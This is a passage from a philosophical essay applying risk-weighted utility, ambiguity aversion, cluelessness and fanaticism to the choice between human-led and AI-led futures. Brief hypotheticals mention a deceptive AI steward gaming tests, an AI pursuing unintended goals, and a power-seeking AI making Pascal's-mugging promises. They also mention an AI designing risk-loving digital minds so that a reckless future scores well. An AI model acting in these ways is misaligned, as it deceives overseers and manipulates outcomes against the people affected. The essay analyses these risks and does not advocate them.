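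The argument about extinction can also apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Most people today are risk-averse, and future populations probably will be too. If everyone's choices must reflect those people's attitudes to risk, even a donor who is comfortable with risk may have to rank hastening extinction above preventing it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the climbing example supports this view. The leader may have a duty to turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. On this account, a few developers would wrong people by handing power to AI systems without their consent, and so would a few politicians who gambled everyone's future on their own judgement.

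They also ask why other people's attitudes to risk should matter. If those attitudes are just a personal style of pursuing goals and don't reflect what is good for people, there seems little reason to adopt them, except perhaps for elected representatives and legal proxies. A government deciding on a handoff would fall under that exception for its own citizens, but not for people born a thousand years from now, who didn't elect it.

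### People who may never exist

Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk can't guide choices about the long-run future, because the calculation it requires fails there. One way to take a group's attitudes into account is to combine everyone's risk functions and apply the result to total welfare, as Pettigrew does. The other is to score each person's prospects using that person's own risk function and add up the scores.

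For a fixed group of people, expected value gives the same answer either way, but risk-weighted scores don't, as an example based on the Allais choices shows. Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p², and each gets twice as much utility from $5 million as from $1 million.

| Policy | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps a certain million | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $1m, Bob $5m | Ann $1m, Bob $0 |
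| Ann risks getting nothing | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $5m, Bob $1m | Ann $0, Bob $1m |

Whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay out the same prizes, though possibly to different people. Total welfare is therefore the same, and anyone who applies a shared risk function to the total must be indifferent. But Ann and Bob both prefer the policy that lets Ann keep her million. It scores 1 for Ann and 0.02 for Bob, while the other policy scores 0.9901 and 0.0121. Mogensen thinks a principle based on respect for people's attitudes can't permit ignoring what they both want, so it must score each person separately.

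That method has the same problem as Harsanyi's theorem. H and A would contain different people, and someone who exists only in some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others. We could do the calculation by setting the missing level at zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have a welfare of zero, since they have no level of welfare at all, just as they have no height. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future.

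A more promising repair scores each possible population separately, assuming that it exists, and then applies the risk function again to those scores. Mogensen gives an example in which this goes wrong. An option has three equally likely results, each with a different population, and scores 6.67. If one result gains a person whose life is worth living, the score falls to 4.56, though nobody else is affected. Two results now contain the same people, so the method discounts each person's good prospects once within that population and again when it compares populations.

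According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function, not the final decision, has to be justified to the people affected. The calculation for total welfare can then go ahead even when populations differ. But it is hard to see what anyone using it could say to Ann and Bob if it led to the policy they both disliked. The utilitarians Pettigrew is addressing also care only about producing good outcomes, so they have no obvious reason to defer to other people's feelings about risk. They could reject the Risk Principle and use a different risk function, including a neutral one.

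Future people's attitudes to risk may also depend on the decision itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a person who could have a child now, with even chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the child who results from it, because the cautious child's standards favor waiting and the risk-loving child's favor having a child now.

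Judging each option by the attitudes it would create avoids the contradiction but has its own fault. A parent who moves to a hectic city might raise a child who enjoys risk, while moving to a pleasant suburb might produce a cautious child. Suppose both children would face the same gamble, except that every outcome is slightly worse in the city. On this approach, the parent should still choose the city. A steward could likewise make a reckless future score well by creating people who don't mind danger. An AI system could do this by designing digital minds to love risk, and a dictator could do it by controlling every school.

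### Wanting to be the one who makes a difference

People often explain a cautious choice by saying that they don't want their effort to go to waste. Wanting to avoid a terrible future is a different concern, and it can lead to the opposite choice. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor with $1,000 who believes that reducing the risk of extinction does the most good on average, but that this money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. The donor gives to a health charity instead, because the gift will almost certainly achieve something. This reduces the risk that the donor has no impact, but does nothing to make the world's future less risky.

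The choice between futures gives an example with larger numbers. Suppose a research project would cut A's chance of an outcome worth −40 from 10% to 9% and raise its chance of an outcome worth 10 by one percentage point. An alternative project would certainly improve every outcome by 0.1 points.

| How the person judges the projects | Research on preventing disaster | Certain small improvement |
|---|---|---|
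| Expected value | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk-weighted value of the future, with k = 2 | 0.905 | 0.1 |
| Risk-weighted value of the person's own difference, with k = 2 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

Caution about how the future turns out nearly doubles the value of the research, because the research makes the worst outcome less likely. If people are instead cautious about the difference they make themselves, the value is divided by a hundred, because there is a 99% chance that the research changes nothing. People with either kind of caution could truthfully call themselves risk-averse. In other cases, caution about the future can count against preventing extinction, as it does in Pettigrew's model.

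Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, if a person does nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A first action would make it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, so the person certainly adds 10. A second would make it worth 10 on heads and 25 on tails, so the person adds either nothing or 25. The second action is better for the world, because it gives even chances of 10 and 25 instead of 10 and 20. But when r(p) = p² is applied to the difference the person makes, the first action scores 10 and the second 6.25.

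Groups can do even worse. Two people each choose between a safe project that certainly saves two lives but does a small harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But each may pick the safe project to be sure of personally saving someone, in which case they still save four lives but do the harm twice.

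Research on a handoff could easily have this structure. Several teams might each test a different way of checking whether an AI system's values are good, knowing that only one method is likely to work. Each team would face a high chance of failure even though the field as a whole would not. If every researcher moved to a project with a guaranteed small result, nobody would waste a career, but the chance of a disastrous handoff would not change.

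## When the probabilities are unknown

The scores for A so far are based on an assumed 10% chance of an outcome worth −40, but nobody could know that probability so exactly. Expected value and Buchak's risk-weighted scores can't reflect this ambiguity, because both use a single probability for each outcome.

### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix in either case. Many still prefer that urn when only 49 of its balls are the winning colour.

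No single set of probabilities can explain these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think the same of black. But the two chances must add up to 100%, because every ball is red or black.

Another of Ellsberg's urns has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". This breaks the sure-thing principle, because adding yellow to both bets changes them in the same way. Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people kept these preferences after considering the conflict with the principle. They included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the preferences violate.

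On Ellsberg's account, ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information people have. A probability can therefore be ambiguous even when people have plenty of evidence, if it conflicts.

### Working with a set of probabilities

One way to represent ambiguity is to keep every set of probabilities that is reasonable given the evidence. In the urn with three colours, red has a one-third chance, while black's chance could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds. An option then has a range of expected values instead of a single one.

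The alpha-maximin rule turns that range into a score by giving a weight of α to the highest expected value and 1 − α to the lowest. A person with an α below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse, and one with an α above 0.5 is ambiguity-seeking. When α is 0, only the lowest expected value counts. Economists call this special case maxmin, and *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) derives it from a set of axioms.

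Under one of those axioms, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why this appeals to people who dislike ambiguity. A bet on either red or black could have no chance of winning, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour has exactly a 50% chance, whatever is in the urn.

To apply the rule to H and A, suppose that A's chance of −40 could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Its chance of 10 stays at 50%, so its chance of 90 falls from 50% to 30% as the chance of −40 rises. Each percentage point added to the chance of −40 lowers A's expected value by 1.3, from a maximum of 50 to a minimum of 24. A therefore scores 24 + 26α. If H's probabilities are known, H scores 30 and wins only if α is below about 0.23, which means giving the lowest expected value more than three times as much weight as the highest.

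H's probabilities are unlikely to be known exactly either. If its chance of being worth 40 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, its expected value runs from 26 to 34 and it scores 26 + 8α. The threshold then falls to about 0.11. If the range is 20% to 80%, H's lowest expected value is 24, the same as A's, and even a person following maxmin would have no reason to prefer H. Ambiguity aversion supports human leadership only if people know considerably more about how a human-led future would go than about how an AI-led one would.

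Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest expected value and its expected value on a person's best estimate of the probabilities. The more confident the person is in that estimate, the more weight it gets. If the best estimate of A's danger is 10%, A's expected value on that estimate is 37. H, at a known 30, ranks higher if the best estimate gets less than about 46% of the weight. Unlike alpha-maximin, this rule gives no direct weight to the possibility that A poses no danger.

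### Arguments for and against ambiguity aversion

Ellsberg imagines a critic who says that ambiguity-averse people count the bad possibilities twice, first in their best estimate and again by giving them extra weight when they choose. The cautious person replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence. They would act on it in a bet for pennies, but when the stakes are important they want an option that does reasonably well whichever probabilities are right. In the version of the example where H's probabilities are known, H is such an option, because a mistake about the danger of AI can't change its expected value.

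This is a good reason for humility when a few researchers' guesses about AI could decide everyone's future. Turning that humility into a rule is harder, because the result depends heavily on which probabilities count as reasonable. In the table, H stays at 30 and only the upper limit on A's danger changes.

| Range for A's chance of −40 | A's expected value | H wins if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15% | 30.5 to 50 | Never |
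| 0 to 20% | 24 to 50 | 0.23 |
| 0 to 30% | 11 to 50 | 0.49 |
| 0 to 40% | −2 to 50 | 0.62 |

Two people could have the same α and the same best estimate of A's danger, and still disagree because one takes a pessimistic expert seriously and the other doesn't. There is no accepted method for setting the limits of the range. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) considers the suggestion that the range should include every chance the evidence hasn't ruled out. The philosopher James Joyce gives a counterexample in which a coin is drawn at random from a collection where every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, yet the right probability to assign to heads is exactly 50%. Similarly, not knowing whether an AI system is kind or cruel justifies a wide range of probabilities only if the evidence also fails to show how likely each possibility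 is.

Another objection is that ambiguity-averse people can have reason to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept this behaviour, along with sensitivity to sunk costs. Most economists would consider both irrational.

Suppose a person can have 40 points for certain or bet on a fair coin, winning 100 if it lands heads. Under maxmin the bet is worth 50, so they plan to take it. A friend has seen how the coin landed and the color of a ball drawn from Ellsberg's unknown urn. The friend offers to say whether they match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the chance that the ball is red, and if they don't, it becomes the chance that the ball is black. Either chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. Both answers therefore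 reduce the bet's lowest expected value to zero, and the person takes the 40. They can foresee this, so they would give as many as 10 points to stop the friend from speaking.

The example also shows how ambiguity aversion can produce inconsistent plans, since the person will abandon the plan to bet whichever answer they hear. An α of 0.25 gives the same result, because the bet's score drops from 50 to 25. Tests of an AI steward could raise a similar problem. A good result might be reassuring from an honest system but alarming from a deceptive one, so officials who didn't know which kind they had might prefer not to run the test. They could avoid this by committing to a plan in advance, as risk-avoidant people can, but then they would have to ignore their own later scores.

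These objections are stronger against alpha-maximin than against the general advice to look for options that hold up under many assumptions. Someone can follow that advice without choosing an α by checking how high A's danger would have to be before H was better (about 15% in the example).

### Ambiguity in the world as it is

The odds we face are already unknown, which weakens some people's objection that a handoff would replace a familiar situation with unknown odds. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite estimates of the risk of human extinction that range from around 1% to 50%. They therefore ask whether an altruist should dislike ambiguity about the state of the world or only about the difference their own action makes. As with risk, they think the state of the world matters more.

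They illustrate this with Ellsberg's urns. A person already stands to win $100 if the unknown urn produces a red ball, and can add a bet on black from either urn. On its own, the bet on the known urn looks safer because it is less ambiguous. But adding the bet on the unknown urn removes all ambiguity from the final result, because the person then wins $100 whichever colour comes out.

Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that disaster prevention, such as preparing for pandemics, adds to the existing ambiguity. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though they acknowledge that some philosophers defend it.

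Ambiguity aversion can even make work on preventing disaster more attractive. Suppose a research project would halve A's chance of −40, whatever that chance is, and raise its chance of 90 to match. A's range of expected values would narrow from 24–50 to 37–50. At the best estimate of 10%, the project adds 6.5 points. For someone with an α of 0.1, it raises A's score from 26.6 to 38.3, a gain of 11.7. The gain is larger because the project helps most if the chance of disaster is high, and this person gives that possibility the most weight.

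Buchak reaches a more mixed conclusion by comparing three programmes that each add one point of expected value. The first brings a small, reliable improvement. The second, like insurance, lowers the chance of a terrible outcome by one percentage point. The third, like a lottery ticket, raises the chance of a wonderful outcome by one percentage point. A risk-avoidant person ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. An ambiguity-averse person ranks the reliable improvement first, because nobody knows exactly how much the other two programmes change the probabilities. If each might change them by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points, someone with an α of 0.25 values either programme at only half a point.

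A person who is both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse ranks the lottery ticket last, but whether they prefer the insurance or the reliable improvement depends on which attitude is stronger. In Buchak's example, only ambiguity aversion can make the reliable improvement the best of the three. Buchak also accepts that an ambiguity-averse person may favour a programme with uncertain effects if it reduces existing ambiguity.

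Handing control to AI systems in the hope of a near-best future is like buying the lottery ticket, while doing so because people seem likely to ruin things is like buying the insurance, if the AI systems really would be safer. The two handoffs could look equally unfamiliar, but a cautious person has much more reason to consider the second.

### When neither future can be ranked

When a wide range of probabilities is reasonable, there may also be no way to rank the options. Philosophers discuss this problem as cluelessness, the worry that an action's most important effects lie so far in the future that nobody can say whether they will be good. Mogensen repeats a story, passed on by a priest, about a boy who saved another child, said to be Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

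Greaves argues that much of our ignorance about distant effects is harmless. Helping someone across a road could lead to the birth of a dictator, but so could not helping, and neither is more likely to do so, so the possibilities cancel out. Cases are difficult when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Distributing nets to prevent malaria, for example, might make the future population larger or smaller, and a larger population might be better or worse. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects this distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

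The choice between human and AI stewards is one of the difficult cases. People might neglect digital minds for as long as they stay in charge, while AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended. These dangers are too different to cancel out the way the accidental effects of crossing a road do.

Mogensen examines the maximality rule for such cases. Under this rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. Mogensen applies it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a seriously ill child. Extremely small changes in the risk of human extinction could matter more than the direct benefits of either charity. Since nobody knows which donation would lower that risk, Mogensen argues that the rule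 doesn't require anyone to prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice, but knows of no convincing decision theory that supports this without understating our uncertainty.

In the example, A is better than H if A's danger is below about 15% and worse if it is above. A range of 0 to 20% includes both possibilities, so the maximality rule permits either choice. That doesn't make H and A equally good. If they were, adding one point to each of H's outcomes would make H better. But H would then be worth 31, which is still between A's lowest value of 24 and its highest of 50. To be better on every reasonable set of probabilities, H would need to gain more than 20 points, or A more than 6.

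Whether one option is better on every set of probabilities also depends on how the probabilities are related. People in a human-led future would use many of the same AI systems, so facts that made A dangerous would probably make H worse too. Suppose H's chance of being worth 40 falls from 70% to 30% as A's danger rises from 0 to 20%. A's lead over H then falls from 16 points to −2. If A's danger could be no higher than 17%, A would be better across the whole range. Comparing A's worst case with H's best case would miss this, because the two cases couldn't both be true.

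Refusing to rank options can leave people worse off. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a person is offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the claim's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the maximality rule permits the person to refuse each bet and end up with nothing. A civilisation could lose value in the same way by giving up the improved H, worth 31, for A, and later giving up A for the original H, worth 30. The rule permits both changes, even though together they guarantee a loss of one point.

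Adding another option can also change whether H is permitted. Suppose people could hand over power to systems trained by a different method, one that is dangerous exactly when A's method is safe. The expected value of this second handoff rises from 24 to 50 as A's falls from 50 to 24. One of the two handoffs therefore always has an expected value of at least 37, so H is never the best option. The maximality rule still permits H, because neither handoff is always better than it. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, forbids H because it isn't the best option on any reasonable set of probabilities. If people could also choose between the two handoffs by tossing a fair coin, the toss would have an expected value of exactly 37 on every set, so the maximality rule would forbid H as well.

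If H and A can't be ranked, the rule gives no reason to prefer H just because people are in charge now. Other moral reasons, such as the need for people's consent, could still decide the matter. Greaves notes that an arbitrary choice between equally good options shouldn't trouble anyone, whereas this kind of choice feels much worse. Greaves's most promising explanation is that there may be no fact of the matter about which option is permissible.

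Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range of probabilities is ever wide enough to undermine their case for work on the long-run future. They calculate that spending on AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100, compared with about 0.025 for malaria nets, if the expected number of future people were only 100 trillion, the chance of an AI catastrophe were only 0.001%, and a billion dollars of careful spending reduced that chance by only 0.001% of its original value. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable, though they admit that this is contentious. Even if they are right, their argument helps much less with choosing a steward. Making A's disaster less likely improves A under every set of probabilities that includes some danger, but choosing A over H is better under some sets and worse under others.

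### Familiarity with people

Human leaders may seem less ambiguous because people have so much experience of one another. Ellsberg imagines an American who has never heard of cricket. This person might happily bet on the coin toss that decides who bats first, but be reluctant to bet heavily on who will win the match. A lifelong cricket fan would probably feel more at ease betting on the match, but that feeling reflects knowledge only if the fan is good at predicting winners, which takes more than knowing the rules and the players' names.

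We know some things about human rule from experience, such as that very few rulers have wanted everyone to die. Yet Ellsberg lists how well a new president will perform among his examples of ambiguous prospects, even though voters may have known the candidate for years.

Familiarity helps even less over long periods. Greaves and MacAskill consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits that science could bring. They knew a lot about human nature, but that wouldn't have been enough for them to see what mattered most.

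The example shows roughly how much people would need to know. Suppose H's chance of a lasting dictatorship, worth −40, could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and any increase in it lowers H's chance of the outcome worth 20 by the same amount. H's expected value then ranges from 24 to 30 and A's from 24 to 50, so no degree of ambiguity aversion favours H. Anyone who prefers human leadership on these grounds has to be confident that the risk of such a dictatorship is below 10%.

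A range of possible probabilities can't justify all of people's dislike of the unfamiliar. Suppose a player draws a ball from one of Ellsberg's urns, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the two colours match. The chance of winning is 50% with an even mix of balls and higher with any other mix, such as 58% when 70 of the 100 balls are red. The urn with the unknown mix therefore can't be the worse choice and might be better, yet people in experiments often avoid it.

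People can test their preference by imagining the two futures with their outcomes and ranges of probability unchanged, but without being told which one has human leaders. If they no longer prefer the human-led future, their preference was based on something other than its odds. They may still have a good reason for wanting people in charge, such as the fear and helplessness that many would feel under AI rule. But that harm is part of the AI-led future, so it should lower the value of that future's outcomes, and it doesn't make their probabilities less certain.

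## Tiny chances of enormous value or suffering

All the outcomes in the example of H and A lie between −40 and 90, but nobody can be sure that the real possibilities stop there. A very small chance of something far outside that range can decide the comparison. Suppose A also has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth a billion, and the probabilities of its other outcomes shrink slightly to compensate. A's expected value rises from 37 to about 1,037. It would still be higher than H's even if all A's other outcomes were worth −900. If that outcome is worth minus a billion instead, A's expected value falls to about −963, far below H's.

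Much smaller chances matter too. A's original lead is 7 points, so a seven-in-a-billion chance of the outcome worth minus a billion would cancel it.

The best feasible future is worth 100 on this scale, so a billion stands for something that seems impossible today. But current ideas about what is feasible could be wrong. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example based on a proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Ranking by expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

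### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism is the view that a sure good, however large, is worse than any chance, however small, of a large enough finite good. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept it. For them, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is better than a guaranteed 30 points once the prize is above 30 million points.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a story Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying. But if he thinks there is any chance the promise is true, the mugger can keep raising the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An AI system that wanted power could make the same kind of promise.

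The mugger's trick fails if Pascal's confidence in the promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Someone can therefore accept fanaticism, which is a view about how to weigh tiny chances, and still refuse the mugger because they think the promise is too unlikely for its size.

Fanaticism also has a negative form. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that any certain loss is better than some tiny chance of a large enough loss. A negative fanatic would give up almost anything to make a terrible enough outcome very slightly less likely.

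### The devil's deals

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that looks unreasonable. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives 100 years and has about a 99.8% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

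Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 693 of them the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000 swaps, a working ticket would give the person a number of years with 50,001 digits, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. It fails, and the person dies that night.

There are three ways to respond. A reckless person makes every swap, as fanaticism implies they should. A timid person stops at some point, and must then accept that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a 0.1% fall in the chance of winning it. The third option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Someone who does so can say that every swap is an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

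Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the devil can make each drop in probability as small as he likes. He can also offer years of suffering, with each swap making the suffering ten times as long and slightly less likely. Someone who refuses every swap prefers a guaranteed year of suffering to a tiny chance of a vast amount, while someone who accepts at some point will allow any increase in suffering to make it slightly less likely.

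A civilisation could face a similar series of deals. Each new generation of AI systems might offer a future ten times as good as the previous generation offered, in return for another 0.1% risk of losing everything. People who accepted each deal on its merits would probably lose everything within 700 deals.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is very counterintuitive, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results give reason to distrust the feeling that tiny chances don't matter, but they don't show that a tiny chance of a prize should matter in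 proportion to the prize's size. People may also be equally bad at imagining enormous prizes.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments assumes that multiplying every value by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. Anyone who accepts this but rejects fanaticism must believe that there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. People who think value levels off avoid this sharp boundary by rejecting the assumption, since they think multiplying every value can change the ranking by moving the outcomes closer to the ceiling.

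The Egyptology argument is harder to avoid. It adapts an old objection to the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Most philosophers find this absurd, because nothing anyone does now can affect ancient Egypt.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timid people face a similar problem. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of creating a trillion happy lives, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a single happy life. The first is obviously better. Now suppose one happy person will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly those cases where the first project would succeed, whichever project goes ahead. The first project now gives a 10% chance of a trillion and one lives, and the second gives very slightly more than a 10% chance of one life. With some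 numbers like these, a timid person must deny that the first project is better, because of a person whom neither project affects.

Wilkinson's version uses uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. This person also cares about the total value in the world, including whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know little about. If their uncertainty about the Indus Valley is wide enough and has fat tails, a risky option with a large enough prize will first-order stochastically dominate the safe one, so they must prefer the risky option. Tarsney described this effect of background uncertainty.

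But suppose archaeologists could find out exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. The background would then be a fixed number, and adding the same number to both options shouldn't change their ranking. So the person knows they would stop preferring the risky option whatever the archaeologists found. It seems irrational to hold a preference that any possible discovery would remove.

The uncertainty has to be very wide for this to happen. With a Cauchy distribution, Wilkinson's condition requires a width of about a million lives for a one-in-a-million gamble against one life. For a one-in-a-billion gamble against a thousand lives, the width would have to be a million times larger.

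### Russell's replies

Russell argues that the principles behind these arguments conflict with fanaticism when they apply without restriction. The argument about the distant galaxy relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes which is better. Imagine tossing a coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss, 2 happy lives come into existence. If it takes two, 4 do, if it takes three, 8 do, and so on. Call the number of lives W. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on the same tosses and one extra coin.

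| Extra coin | Lives from X | Lives from Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W |

X has a 50% chance of creating 1 life, a 25% chance of 3 and a 12.5% chance of 7. The original gamble has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so it is better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that having the original gamble both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there, even though both arrangements always create 2W lives.

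Russell keeps dominance, so either separability is false or something besides the number of happy lives matters. Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes still supports fanaticism, but it is hard to see why anyone would believe the restricted version and not the general one.

The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness, because fanatics also hold preferences that they would lose whatever they learned. If fanaticism is true, some gambles with ever larger prizes are better than any result they can produce. Suppose there are two separate gambles of this kind, and the second is better because its prizes are slightly larger. Whatever result the second gamble produces, it will be worse than the first gamble, which nobody has played yet. A fanatic therefore knows in advance that they will stop preferring the second gamble to the first once they learn the second one's result.

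In reply, Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* proposes a different restriction, that Separability should apply only when the unaffected events are statistically independent of the options, as events in ancient Egypt are. Russell's contradiction then doesn't arise, because X and Y depend on the same coins. Wilkinson supports the restriction by pointing out that learning about independent background events leaves a person with the same two options, except that every outcome is better or worse by the same amount.

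This reply rescues the Egyptology argument, and the restriction isn't arbitrary. But together with dominance, the restricted principle implies fanaticism and almost every ranking that expected value gives. Someone who feels sure that caution is sometimes reasonable can therefore treat the argument as a reason to doubt the principle. Russell thinks every consistent position is strange, and doesn't choose between them.

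### Ignoring small probabilities

A simple solution is to treat any small enough probability as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. If the threshold were one in 10,000, A's new outcome would not count, whether it was worth a billion or minus a billion, and A would be back at 37.

Monton argues that people live only once, and not long enough to expect a fanatical gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so even very unlikely gambles could succeed for someone. This reply is good for donations but weaker for the choice of steward, which humanity may make only once.

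The main difficulty with ignoring tiny chances is that the size of a chance depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. A 1% chance of disaster could consist of 1,000 different disasters, each with a chance of one in 100,000. Someone who considered them separately would ignore them all. Similarly, if people transferred power to AI gradually, in 1,000 steps that each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, they could ignore the danger at every step and still face a total risk of about 1%.

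Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule by applying the threshold to the two ends of the distribution. They rank outcomes by value, set aside the best and worst up to a fixed total probability at each end, and use those only to break ties. This solves the problem of description, since it no longer matters how many kinds of disaster there are. But it makes the threshold extremely important. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a slightly larger chance of creating one life. The rule also permits gambles on tiny chances just above the threshold, which seem hardly more sensible than those just below.

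A threshold high enough to exclude every unwelcome long shot might exclude too much. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses mainstream work on the long-run future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, discounting tiny chances protects people from cases like Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it doesn't undermine longtermism. A's 10% chance of −40 is far above any plausible threshold for discounting.

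### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Other ways of controlling the tails treat good and bad outcomes differently. The table shows how adding a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme outcome affects A.

| How a person ranks futures | Original A | Chance of a billion | Chance of minus a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 37 | 1,037 | −963 |
| Ignoring chances below one in 10,000 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
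| Expected value, with a floor of −100 and a ceiling of 100 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Risk-weighted value, with k = 2 | 13.3 | 13.3 | −1,987 |

In the last row, which uses Buchak's theory, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome counts as one in a trillion. A risk-avoidant person would therefore give almost no weight to the chance of a billion, but would give the chance of minus a billion about twice as much weight as a risk-neutral person does. If A had both chances, its expected value would still be about 37, but its risk-weighted value would be about −1,987.

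Buchak's theory doesn't even rule out fanaticism about good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a tiny weight is still more than zero, so a large enough prize can make up for it. In the example, raising the prize from a billion to a million billion would add 1,000 points to A's risk-weighted value. To prevent this, a risk-avoidant person also needs to put a ceiling on value.

A curve with an upper limit but no lower limit has the same asymmetry. On the earlier curve, 1 − e^(−w/c) with c = 50, a one-in-a-million chance of the best imaginable future adds less than a millionth of a point to A's expected value. But a one-in-a-million chance of a welfare of −1,000, only 25 times as bad as A's original worst outcome, lowers it from 0.30 to about −485.

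This curve was attractive because welfare elsewhere in the universe doesn't change its rankings. Russell shows that if adding the same amount to every outcome never changes a ranking, a person who is cautious about gains must be equally cautious about losses of any size. Each further loss on the curve then matters more than the one before, and a tiny chance of a large enough loss outweighs anything else. So people who want a ceiling on value, and who also think welfare in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect choices today, are likely to end up as negative fanatics.

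Adding a floor prevents this, but makes people willing to gamble when things are already very bad. Under theories with a ceiling, long shots can also be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the conspiracy theory is false, the world is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. If it is true, even a small improvement would add much more. An act that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true could therefore be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

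### When expected value and variance don't exist

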